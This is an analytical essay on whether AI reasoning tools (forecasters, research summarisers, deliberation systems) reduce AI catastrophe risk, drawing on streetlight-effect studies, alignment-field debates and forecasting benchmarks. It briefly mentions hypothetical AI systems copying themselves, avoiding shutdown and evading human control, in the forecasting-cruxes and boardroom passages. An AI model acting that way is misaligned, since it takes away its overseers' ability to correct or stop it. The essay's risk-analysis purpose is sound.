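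The team then tested this on 180 people, who searched for gems in groups of five. Each of five mountains hid a cheap topaz (60% of the time), a ruby (20%) or a valuable diamond (20%). Over 720 rounds, groups that saw the location of a ruby at the start earned about 5% less than groups that saw nothing. In rounds with at least one diamond, they were 56% less likely to find one. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference. Competition weakened the effect. When at most three players could profit from the same mountain, seeing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, although it still seemed to reduce discoveries. When only one player could profit, seeing a ruby had no significant effect.

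Something similar seems to happen in medical genetics. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes extremely low "good" cholesterol. They pursued it for years, and it was 1999 before a scientist established that a different gene was responsible. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, although there were similar numbers of papers on the two diseases.

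Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for this pattern across several thousand diseases. Where geneticists had found a moderately promising gene by 2000, a later breakthrough was 11 to 16 percentage points less likely, depending on the estimate, than where they had found only poor leads. Breakthroughs also came about two to three years later. Diseases with a moderate lead might have had no better gene to find, but the delay remained among diseases that eventually had a breakthrough. The team got similar results when they used the fact that scientists tend to start with genes that humans share with laboratory mice, which are more convenient to study. As in the gem game, the effect disappeared where many scientists were competing.

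Scientists can keep focusing for decades on what was easy to study early on. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that the 16% of human genes that scientists had written about by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. They could predict fairly well how many papers a gene had from just 15 physical, chemical and biological features, such as its length and how much of its product cells make. These features affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show genetic signs of importance, but they received about thirteen times as much attention.

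Some of this neglect may be reasonable. In *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found that the least-studied genes tend to be less active and work in fewer tissues, so studying them may require special experiments. A scientist who avoids them may be starting where the search is easier, like the man who looks under the lamp first.

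But scientists also neglect little-studied genes after experiments have identified them. Modern methods can test nearly all human genes at once, which should remove the advantage of familiar ones. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 148 studies that measured gene activity in this way. The experiments had picked out 18,295 genes, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them, mostly ones that scientists already knew well. Fear of being ignored doesn't justify this, since papers on less popular genes generally get more citations, although the team didn't find this pattern among studies of this type.

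This result gives reason to doubt that better tools will draw attention to neglected dangers. An AI system might give a government a list of fifty risks, including several its officials had never considered, and they might still write their report about the three they already understood.

### Do AI tools widen the search?

Whether AI narrows or widens research is an open question, but the largest studies mostly suggest narrowing. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to find the papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. To measure the range of topics, the team placed each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together.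 Batches of AI papers spanned 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers, and they clustered in areas with plentiful data. Most of the evidence concerns older kinds of machine learning, but early results for generative AI also suggest narrowing.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million works in all fields and also found that research using AI was concentrated in a few topics. In most fields, journals retracted this research more often than research that didn't use AI. By contrast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more novel on average and attracted more citations, though much depended on how the researchers used it. These findings are compatible, because each paper may be more original than it would have been without AI while the papers as a group cover a narrower range of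 topics.

The closest thing to an experiment is the 2021 release of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It gave biologists predicted structures for huge numbers of proteins that nobody had examined in a laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins without a known structure then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one, which they call a "floodlight" effect. Early drug research on the same proteins showed no comparable increase.

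Mohnen and Gans (2026) reached a much less optimistic conclusion in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. They counted experimentally determined structures and compared proteins that AlphaFold2 predicted better with those it predicted worse. For proteins with full coverage, experiments rose by 41%, but the increase came from further work on proteins that scientists had already solved. First experiments on unsolved proteins did not increase, and they shifted closer to what was already known. Because later AI systems will learn from these experiments, the narrowing could reinforce itself.

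Some of this conflict comes from counting different things, since a biologist can write about a protein using its predicted structure without determining the structure experimentally. That can't be the whole explanation, because *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* also tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) could not rule out that AlphaFold2 had drawn scientists towards problems that suit AI.

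Competition may not reliably solve this problem either, even though it made people explore in the gem game. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents an economic model in which AI makes it easier for firms to combine ideas from distant fields. Up to a point, more automation can encourage firms to be more ambitious. Beyond that point, rivals overtake each new product so quickly that bold projects are no longer profitable, and firms return to small improvements.

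AlphaFold2 is the most hopeful precedent for reasoning tools, because it gave biologists usable answers about proteins they had neglected. But protein folding was a clearly defined problem with a large public archive of correct answers. There is no such archive of AI catastrophes, or of cases where governments narrowly avoided one. A research assistant that summarises published papers will be most useful where people have already published a lot, and a forecaster is easiest to improve on questions that resolve every few weeks. Reasoning tools could make unprecedented questions easier to study if they work equally well on them, but otherwise they may draw their users further towards familiar ones.

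### The same complaint about global poverty

Donors who fund work against poverty have argued about the streetlight effect for years. Many who want to do the most good favour programmes tested in randomised trials, such as handing out mosquito nets. In 2020 John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt argued that this preference had crowded out work on economic growth. Growth has done far more than any charity to reduce poverty, most obviously in China, but nobody can randomly assign economic policies to countries. Halstead and Hillebrandt thought donors should look for ways to support research on growth and advocacy for it. They guessed that about four person-years of investigation would find opportunities substantially better than the leading trial-tested charities.

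The main reply is that we can know growth matters without knowing how to cause it. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who won a Nobel prize for their experiments on poverty, have argued that economists do not really know how to make a poor country grow. Even where the right policy is clear, a donor has to find someone who can persuade the government to adopt it. Growth is the right problem to work on, but there are so many possibilities to search through that an hour's work may achieve almost nothing.

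That reply is weaker than it looks if the potential gain is large enough. Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding $10 billion to a poor country's income. On average it adds $10 million, ten times its cost. But nobody can tell this campaign from one with a one-in-a-million chance by watching it fail, because both will almost certainly fail, and the people running them will be equally sincere. Donors may miss a very valuable opportunity if they refuse to fund either, but they will waste a lot of money if they are willing to fund anything with a large enough potential gain.

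Supporters of trial-tested programmes also have a defence that builders of reasoning tools can't yet use. When a trial shows that mosquito nets prevent deaths from malaria, the donor has found something valuable in itself, even if economic growth would have been better. A tool that forecasts car deliveries reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe only if it eventually improves a decision about dangerous AI, so its supporters are making the same kind of bet as the advocates of growth.

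### The same complaint about alignment

The best-known use of the joke in AI safety is *The Field of AI Alignment*, which John Wentworth posted in December 2024. Wentworth thinks the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists work on easy problems, when they should be working on the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He explains this mainly as a selection effect. In his example, a newcomer named Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors used to monitor it. She learns why this is so hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Another newcomer, Bob, works on having AI systems debate each other. He soon has some small results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, most of the people who remain will be like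 Bob, whether or not his problem matters.

Wentworth adds a less flattering explanation. A third researcher, Carol, glimpses the hard part of Alice's problem, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier almost by reflex. She justifies this afterwards, perhaps by saying that she is making useful progress on a simpler version, or that her work will help align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth blames the way the field recruits, mainly through university effective altruism clubs, and would rather bring in people with roughly the technical ability of someone with a physics PhD.

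Wentworth's post assumes that alignment researchers are working on the wrong problems, links to other posts that argue for this, and apologises to the researchers for being unfair. As Wentworth says, the selection story would work just as well if the easy problems were the right ones. It therefore explains how a field could spend years on the wrong problems because they are easy, without noticing, but it gives no independent reason to think that alignment research has done so.

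One commenter objected in a long reply that much of what Wentworth condemns is ordinary good practice. Mathematicians and engineers usually approach a hard problem by making simplifying assumptions or solving an easier version first. Many of the "core hard problems" of alignment are also not yet in a form that anyone can work on. "We do not know what is going on inside these networks" is true and worrying, but a researcher still has to turn it into a task with a recognisable solution. Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so someone who insists on working on the core problems may spend years on the wrong ones. The commenter gave decision theory as an example, guessing that it once took up about 30% of alignment researchers' time. It had seemed fundamental, but the commenter suspected that one institute had chosen it partly because it was the easiest problem to hire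 people for.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats difficulty as a sign of importance. It also shows the opposite mistake, which is to keep searching in the dark. In the worked example, failing to find the keys after an hour in the dark barely changes where they are likely to be, because the search would probably have failed even if they were there. People who work on a very hard problem can therefore spend years on it without learning whether they chose the right one.

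Another defence of easy work is that it may produce the tools that harder work needs. 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a physics blog post, points out that scientists, unlike drunks, build technology. Someone who needs night-vision goggles to search the park should assemble them under the lamp, where they can see what they are doing. AI developed somewhat like this. Each step towards ChatGPT was a modest change to the system before it, and almost nobody working on the early steps could have built the final product directly.

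The analogy suits builders of reasoning tools very well, since their tools are supposed to help people see. But it also commits them to using those tools where progress is hard. The man has to take his goggles into the park at some point, and they have to work there. If he spends the night improving how well they show the pavement under the lamp, he can't justify that work just by saying he is building goggles.

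Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems of AI safety, argued in 2025 that some safety work that looks easy may be harmful. Dai distinguishes legible problems, which company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, from illegible ones, which they don't understand or tend to overlook. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem remains unsolved. Solving that problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible problems, which won't delay it. Dai argues that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

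Dai credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the counterargument that people sometimes have to solve a legible problem before they can make progress on a less legible one. For example, aligning today's models can teach them something they need to know to align stronger ones. Dai's argument also assumes that leaders wait to release a model until its legible problems are solved. Segerie's evidence that companies leave many known precautions undone suggests that leaders often don't wait. If so, solving a legible problem hastens release less than Dai fears, but making a problem legible also achieves less.

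Dai's distinction provides one of the best arguments for reasoning tools. A system that explained an obscure danger so clearly that a minister refused to approve a deployment until somebody had dealt with it would be doing what Dai recommends. But tools that mainly help companies settle questions they already understand could give them the confidence to go faster. Richardson's geneticists are a warning, because they had the neglected genes in their own data and still wrote about the famous ones.

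### Have reasoning tools had their hour?

The goal of building AI reasoning tools here is to bring about decisions that lower the risk, such as an AI company delaying a release or a government agreeing to inspections. The work would have failed over a given period if a good tool was available to the people who make such decisions, somebody made a serious effort to get them to use it, and no decision changed. If the tool was too weak, or if nobody offered it to them, its lack of influence is little evidence about whether such tools can work.

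By this standard, human forecasting has had enough time to show results, and most organisations still don't use it. Defenders can point to some uses, and people disagree about how well the grants worked, but anyone who expected good forecasts to transform government should be less confident by now.

AI forecasting has had little time to prove itself, because the best systems caught up with exceptional human forecasters only around July 2026. Before then, a minister who wanted the best available forecast had good reason to ask a person. Supporters can also argue that AI forecasts are so much cheaper and faster that the record of human forecasting is a poor guide to how officials will use them. They may be right, but if officials ignored human forecasters because the forecasts were unwelcome, cheaper forecasts won't help.

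Deliberation software is at an even earlier stage. Small projects such as Norma have not yet had a fair chance to influence an AI company or a treaty negotiation, so their failure to do so is no evidence against them.

Research synthesis looks most like the ruby in the gem game, because Elicit has found modest success with its drug-company customers. Continuing to focus on them is rational for a business, and the revenue may pay for a better tool and for the planned expansion into policy and government. But with each year that drug companies remain the main customers, Elicit's supporters should be less sure that the expansion will happen in time.

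The wider field has some of the conditions that made the effect strong in the gem game. Everyone benefits if extinction risk falls, no matter who reduces it, just as every player could share a diamond. People who cared only about the total risk would explore anyway. But employers and funders mostly reward people for their own visible results, and building a working product is a much safer way to get those than spending a year trying to meet a government minister.

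A year without a clear case of influence should lower a supporter's confidence only if the builders seriously tried to influence decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that reasoning tools can influence important decisions about AI, and that if they can, a year of serious attempts has a 60% chance of producing at least one clear case. After a year of attempts without one, the funder's estimate should fall from 30% to about 15%, and after a second to about 6%. It falls more slowly than in the search for the keys because a year of attempts is a less thorough search than an hour under a bright lamp. If the builders spent the year on tournaments and made no attempts, the funder has learned nothing about influence and has one year less to find out.

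A funder can prevent this by agreeing with the builders in advance on what would count as failure. The grant might require that at least one frontier AI company or government consult the tool about a decision on advanced AI by the end of 2027, and that someone who took part in the decision say whether the tool made a difference. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI could take over the work of human AI researchers during 2027, that deadline is rather late.

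## What measured gains in the tools say about risk

Builders of reasoning tools test how well the tools perform, and scores on most of these tests are improving fast. They rarely measure whether the tools changed anyone's decisions. How much we can infer about catastrophic risk from the higher scores depends on what each test measures.

### Scoring a forecast

Most forecasting contests use some version of the Brier score. For each question, take the probability that the forecaster gave, *p*, subtract the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* questions:

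*Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²*

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a parliament will pass its budget by Friday and a 60% chance that a company will release a new AI model in March. The budget passes, so the first forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The company releases nothing, so the second scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The average is 0.185, somewhat better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probabilities they believe.

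ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, adjusts the Brier score for question difficulty and converts it into a Brier Index. Epoch AI explains that a perfect score on this index is 100 and an uninformed guess gets 50. Without the difficulty adjustment, the index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives the forecaster in the example 57.

This kind of scoring works well for elections and share prices but badly for catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 0.1% and another puts it at 2%. If the year passes safely, their penalties are 0.000001 and 0.0004. That difference is about a ninth of the difference between forecasts of 90% and 92% for one ordinary event that then happens. A twentyfold disagreement, which might decide whether a company should release a model, therefore has almost no effect on a forecaster's ranking. If the catastrophe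 happens, the scores will clearly separate the two forecasters, but too late to help.

### AI against the best human forecasters

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model it had tested, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. AI caught up slightly earlier, in July 2026. The best system in the institute's results, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41% of the time.

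Half the questions on ForecastBench come from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics, where a program that can look up a lot of data has an advantage. The other half come from prediction platforms, and the institute thinks these are a better test of judgement because many concern novel, one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these too.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is fair. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Trials have found that teams do better. Good Judgment also doubted that "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?" is the sort of novel question decision-makers need help with. The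 institute had acknowledged that its human baseline was getting old and planned a new round for the autumn.

Metaculus avoids relying on an outdated baseline by asking its professional forecasters to compete each season. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026, but AI is now roughly level with the best people on questions of this kind.

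For AI risk, what the forecasters see before they answer matters more than who is slightly ahead. On ForecastBench's market questions, they see a recent price from the prediction platform, which is in effect a ready-made forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculated that repeating this price would score about 71 on the Brier Index. In August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. But 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than repeating the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested.

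The institute also runs its own simpler models on the same questions with and without the price. They typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. The second score is hardly better than a model would get by answering 50% every time.

A minister asking whether a particular safety rule would prevent a disaster usually has no market price to start from. Systems that can search for information should do better without one than the institute's simpler models did, but a ranking in which everyone could see the price doesn't show how much better.

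### Summaries and agreement

Builders of research-synthesis tools usually measure how many relevant studies a tool finds, how accurately it extracts their data, and how much time it saves. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Christian Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a system called otto-SR on medical reviews. It found 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for the usual method of having two people check each paper, and was about as good at rejecting irrelevant ones. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the human reviewers. The team then used it to repeat and update twelve reviews from Cochrane, a network known for careful summaries of medical evidence. This took two days, and the team estimated that it would normally take about twelve person-years. In three of the reviews, the update changed whether a result was statistically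 significant.

These are impressive gains, and doctors may treat patients better because of them. The gains depend on having many studies of nearly the same question, with results reported in comparable ways. Nobody has run trials to see whether building superintelligence leads to catastrophe. The evidence on AI catastrophe consists mostly of laboratory demonstrations, historical analogies and theoretical arguments, and people who have read all of it still disagree about how much it shows. A tool could find every relevant paper and copy every number correctly without resolving that disagreement. Saving a year of work also reduces the risk only if someone was waiting for the summary and would act on it.

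Deliberation tools are harder to score, because a good discussion has no agreed right answer. Builders usually measure how much participants' views converge and ask them to rate the result. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, describes the best-known experiments, which tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. More than 5,000 people in Britain discussed public questions in small groups. Each member wrote an opinion. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one it expected to do best in a vote. It then revised that statement in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

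Soham De, Bakker and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Supernotes*. Users of the social network X write notes to correct misleading posts. The system combines several of these notes and selects a version that people with different views should find helpful. In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred the combined note to the best existing one about 75% of the time.

Agreement is a poor proxy for safety, though, because people can agree on something false or useless. The heads of five AI companies might all endorse a statement that safety is vital and that none of them can slow down alone. They could rate it as clear, fair and representative of their views, and then go on racing. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either, so if everyone in a group underestimates a danger, its statement may accurately express their shared mistake. In a more relevant experiment, researchers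 would have rivals with something to lose reach an agreement, then check a year later whether they had kept to it.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI catastrophe

The most direct evidence on whether careful forecasting and argument can settle disputes about AI catastrophe comes from people who worked without AI tools. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and discussed their forecasts in four stages. They had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that made others more accurate. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups were still far apart after months of discussion. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

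In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed this with a smaller and more intensive project on AI alone, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together eleven people who were very concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

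Even that movement was partly due to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the new attention AI risk received from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so neither lack of effort nor misunderstanding explains the result.

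The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether, by 2030, an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI had dangerous abilities like copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. So even a forecasting tool that answered this question correctly today, and that both sides trusted completely, would remove only about a twentieth of their disagreement.

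Much of the rest came from deeper assumptions. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The institute asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, as the concerned participants gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%.

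A defender of reasoning tools could reply that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on a number. One participant thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. That is sensible, but the median sceptic's estimate was well below 1%, and voters and companies who would lose out from a slowdown may care a great deal about the difference.

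Evidence might be able to resolve this kind of dispute. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, found that the guests differed mainly over causes and predictions and much less over values. Since most of them want the same thing, better predictions could in principle bring them together, which no forecast could do if they disagreed because some of them didn't mind human extinction. However, the institute's participants also disagreed over causes and predictions, and eight weeks of argument hardly reduced their disagreement.

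Events may narrow disagreements about AI more than argument does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared forecasts that 264 people made in mid-2025 and again nine months later. Participants rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This cut the gap between the groups roughly in half, and AI's progress in the meantime seems the most likely reason. However, the scale measures impact rather than danger, and about three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

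The same panel gave the newest estimates of the danger itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid up to 2030, and a 2% chance if it is slow. A catastrophe here means the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The difference between the two estimates suggests that a reliable forecast of how fast AI will progress would be useful. The figures can't show whether experts have become more worried since 2022, because the questions were different.

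### When only one side of a choice has a number

People may give a forecast too much weight because it is a number. Linda Chang, Erika Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested this in 21 experiments with more than 20,000 participants. Each participant chose between options that were better in different ways, such as an employee more likely to earn a promotion and another more likely to stay with the company. The researchers randomly chose which quality participants saw as a number and which they saw in words or as a picture. People shifted towards the option that was better on the quality shown as a number, even when real money depended on the choice. The researchers think this is partly because numbers are easier to compare.

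None of the experiments was about AI risk, but the same thing could plausibly happen in a company's boardroom. A forecasting tool might give an 85% chance that a rival will release a comparable model within three months, while the safety team says there is a small chance, which nobody knows how to quantify, that the company's own model will evade human control. Even an accurate forecast could make the board more willing to take that risk.

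A safety team may get more attention if it also puts a number on the danger, saying "4%" rather than "unlikely", and this is a real argument for forecasting. But the 85% might come from a system with a record on hundreds of similar questions, and the 4% from three people's intuition. If the board treats them as equally reliable, it is making a different mistake.

Funders choosing between a tool and direct risk work may make the same mistake, because a builder can report an eight-point gain on a leaderboard, while an advocate may only be able to say that a minister seemed more worried after a meeting.

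### Practising where the answers are known

Developers can improve a tool quickly if they have ground truth, a reliable way to find out which answers were right. They have plenty for forecasting, because they can wait and check whether a predicted event happened, such as a budget passing by Friday. Even supporters of AI for epistemics concede that there is very little for conceptual questions, such as whether an AI system is conscious or what it would mean for one to be aligned with human values. An explanation can feel illuminating and be wrong, and people are bad at noticing this at the time. If developers reward a system for explanations that readers find helpful, they may end up with one that is very good at persuading people.

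Developers can make some progress anyway, because current models already have reasonable judgement on many subjects. They can also pay experts to grade the answers. But as AI does more of the other work of building a tool, expert grading will account for more of the cost, and developers will be tempted to build whatever doesn't need it. So the tools will tend to improve fastest where checking is easiest, a form of the streetlight effect. For example, Finnveden, writing for Forethought, notes that it is much easier to check whether someone has built a powerful technology than whether they correctly forecast that releasing it would probably cause an irreversible catastrophe.

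Finnveden replies that models can practice on measurable tasks. Developers could train a capable model only on text from before 2015, ask it about 2025 and check the answers immediately, instead of waiting ten years to test a ten-year forecast. They could have superforecasters and policy analysts correct a system's reasoning. They could also test which kinds of argument lead people to the truth on questions where the experimenter knows the answer, then use those kinds of argument on questions where nobody does. Finnveden suspects that models already understand more about these subjects than they show, so some of the practice would draw out that knowledge.

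This is how people learn many difficult skills, and it might well work. But there is little evidence so far that forecasting skill carries over to the questions that matter most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined the 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known answers. Participants who had forecast these more accurately did not hold consistently higher or lower views of existential risk, so the scores are almost no help in deciding whom to believe about extinction. This is at most weak evidence that the skill fails to carry over, because 38 questions are few and the main groups of participants were about equally accurate. The study also compared people, and AI systems may learn differently.

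The questions policymakers most need answered also differ from those on most leaderboards. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) described the Forecasting Research Institute's work on conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else happens first. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts there thought the systems had probably improved since, but were still behind top superforecasters.

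Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a minister who needs to know what a restriction on AI models would cause. Suppose governments mostly restrict AI models after serious accidents. A forecaster could then correctly predict more accidents in countries with restrictions, even if the restrictions prevent accidents. One way to find the restriction's effect is to forecast the outcome with and without it for every combination of the other relevant circumstances, such as whether there has been a recent accident. Ten circumstances that are each present or absent give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team to forecast but easy for an AI system. At least one company already tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

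The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to see what difference the change made, which they can't do with real governments. A game is much simpler than the world, but the tests should show whether systems that are good at ordinary forecasts are much less accurate on questions about causes.

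Forecasts of AI progress are particularly important to test, since experts think the risk depends so much on its speed. Alexander also pointed out that people in AI safety take forecasts more seriously than most politicians do, so good forecasts of AI progress could quickly influence the field's grants and policy work. Forecasters have a poor record here. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard that month. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of that year. It has since solved one. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast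 was close on four tests of AI ability and too low by 20 percentage points on a fifth, which measured hacking.

To test the training-ground argument convincingly, developers would have to improve a system on one kind of question and score it on another. They could tune it on elections, sport and share prices, then ask it conditional questions, causal questions about Freeciv, and questions about AI progress, without showing it any market prices. A version trained only on old text could attempt ten-year forecasts. If the tuning made the system clearly better at all of these, Finnveden's argument would be much stronger. If the system improved only on elections, sport and share prices, a rising score on an ordinary leaderboard would be no reason to expect better advice about AI catastrophe.

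For conceptual questions, researchers could plant subtle errors in some arguments about AI safety and give all the arguments to two groups of people, only one of which has the tool. The group with the tool should find more of the errors without rejecting more of the sound arguments. A system that had only learned to be persuasive could easily lead people to reject sound arguments too.

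## The dispute over money spent on forecasting

Forecasting is the best-documented case of donors paying for better judgement, because donors have funded it for years and forecasters have publicly debated the results. Most of the money went to human forecasters, the websites where they compete and research on their methods. AI forecasters are newer, so disappointing results from those grants count against AI forecasters only if the same problems would recur.

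### A tool in search of a problem

In spring 2026, Marcus Abramovitch argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, should stop paying for forecasting. His own standing would rise if people came to see forecasting as useful, because he is very good at it. He was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for about a year, and he has made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, a real-money one.

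He thinks people in the field ask how forecasting could lead to better decisions, when they should pick a problem first and then ask which tools would help solve it. He compares them to blockchain enthusiasts, who believe in a technology and look for ways to use it. If forecasts were valuable, he argues, donors would mostly pay teams to answer questions that somebody needed answered. Instead, they have mostly paid for platforms and software, including a programming language.

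Abramovitch estimates that donors in the community have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and that its members have put in thousands of years of work. He accepts that it may have been reasonable to try. Donors who back long shots expect most to fail and hope a few great successes will make up for it, but this works only if they stop funding the ones that keep failing. In other areas, the community can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by one malaria charity, and AI legislation that passed or nearly passed. In forecasting, Abramovitch knows of hardly any case where a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something important.

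He thinks forecasting continues to be funded because it has become part of the community's culture. It is a game that suits people who enjoy being right when others are wrong, and it lets them feel that they are improving the world. For example, someone can spend an evening moving a market on an AI question from 57% to 53% and consider it work. If he is right about the missing decisions, the grants were a poor use of money whether or not people enjoyed forecasting.

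### How much donors have spent

At least one of Abramovitch's figures was wrong. He listed the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for organisations, among the groups that had received millions of dollars. Someone from the centre replied that it had received far less and earned most of its income from clients. Abramovitch said he had added up totals from the main funder's spreadsheets, and promised to correct the post.

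The overall total is uncertain too. One critic guessed that forecasting receives perhaps $10 million a year of the money meant for AI and the long-term future, and thought that even this figure must include projects quite unlike a forecasting platform, such as the AI evaluation group METR. Another participant put it closer to $25 million a year, because many forecasting grants come from funds with other names. Abramovitch's $100 million is a running total, not an annual amount, so the estimates conflict less than they seem to.

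Much of the money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. A commenter on the post wrote that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025. The funder's page about the fund gives no totals, so this figure comes only from the commenter. According to the page, the fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, but "key forecasting grants" continue through other funds, such as the one for work on transformative AI.

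The closure is therefore weak evidence that the funder has lost faith in forecasting. The same commenter expected the closure to make the grants more useful, because forecasting projects will presumably have to meet the same standard as other projects in the fund they apply to. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but still expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027.

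Alexander Berger, who leads Coefficient Giving, reported that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025. If the commenter's figure is right, the Forecasting Fund accounted for less than 1.6% of that.

A small share of a large budget can still be a lot of money to waste. Abramovitch thinks a donor can save a child's life for about $5,000, and at that price $100 million would save 20,000 children. The critic who gave the $10 million figure objected that the money came from budgets for AI and the long-term future and would never have paid for mosquito nets, so the fair comparison is with other work on AI.

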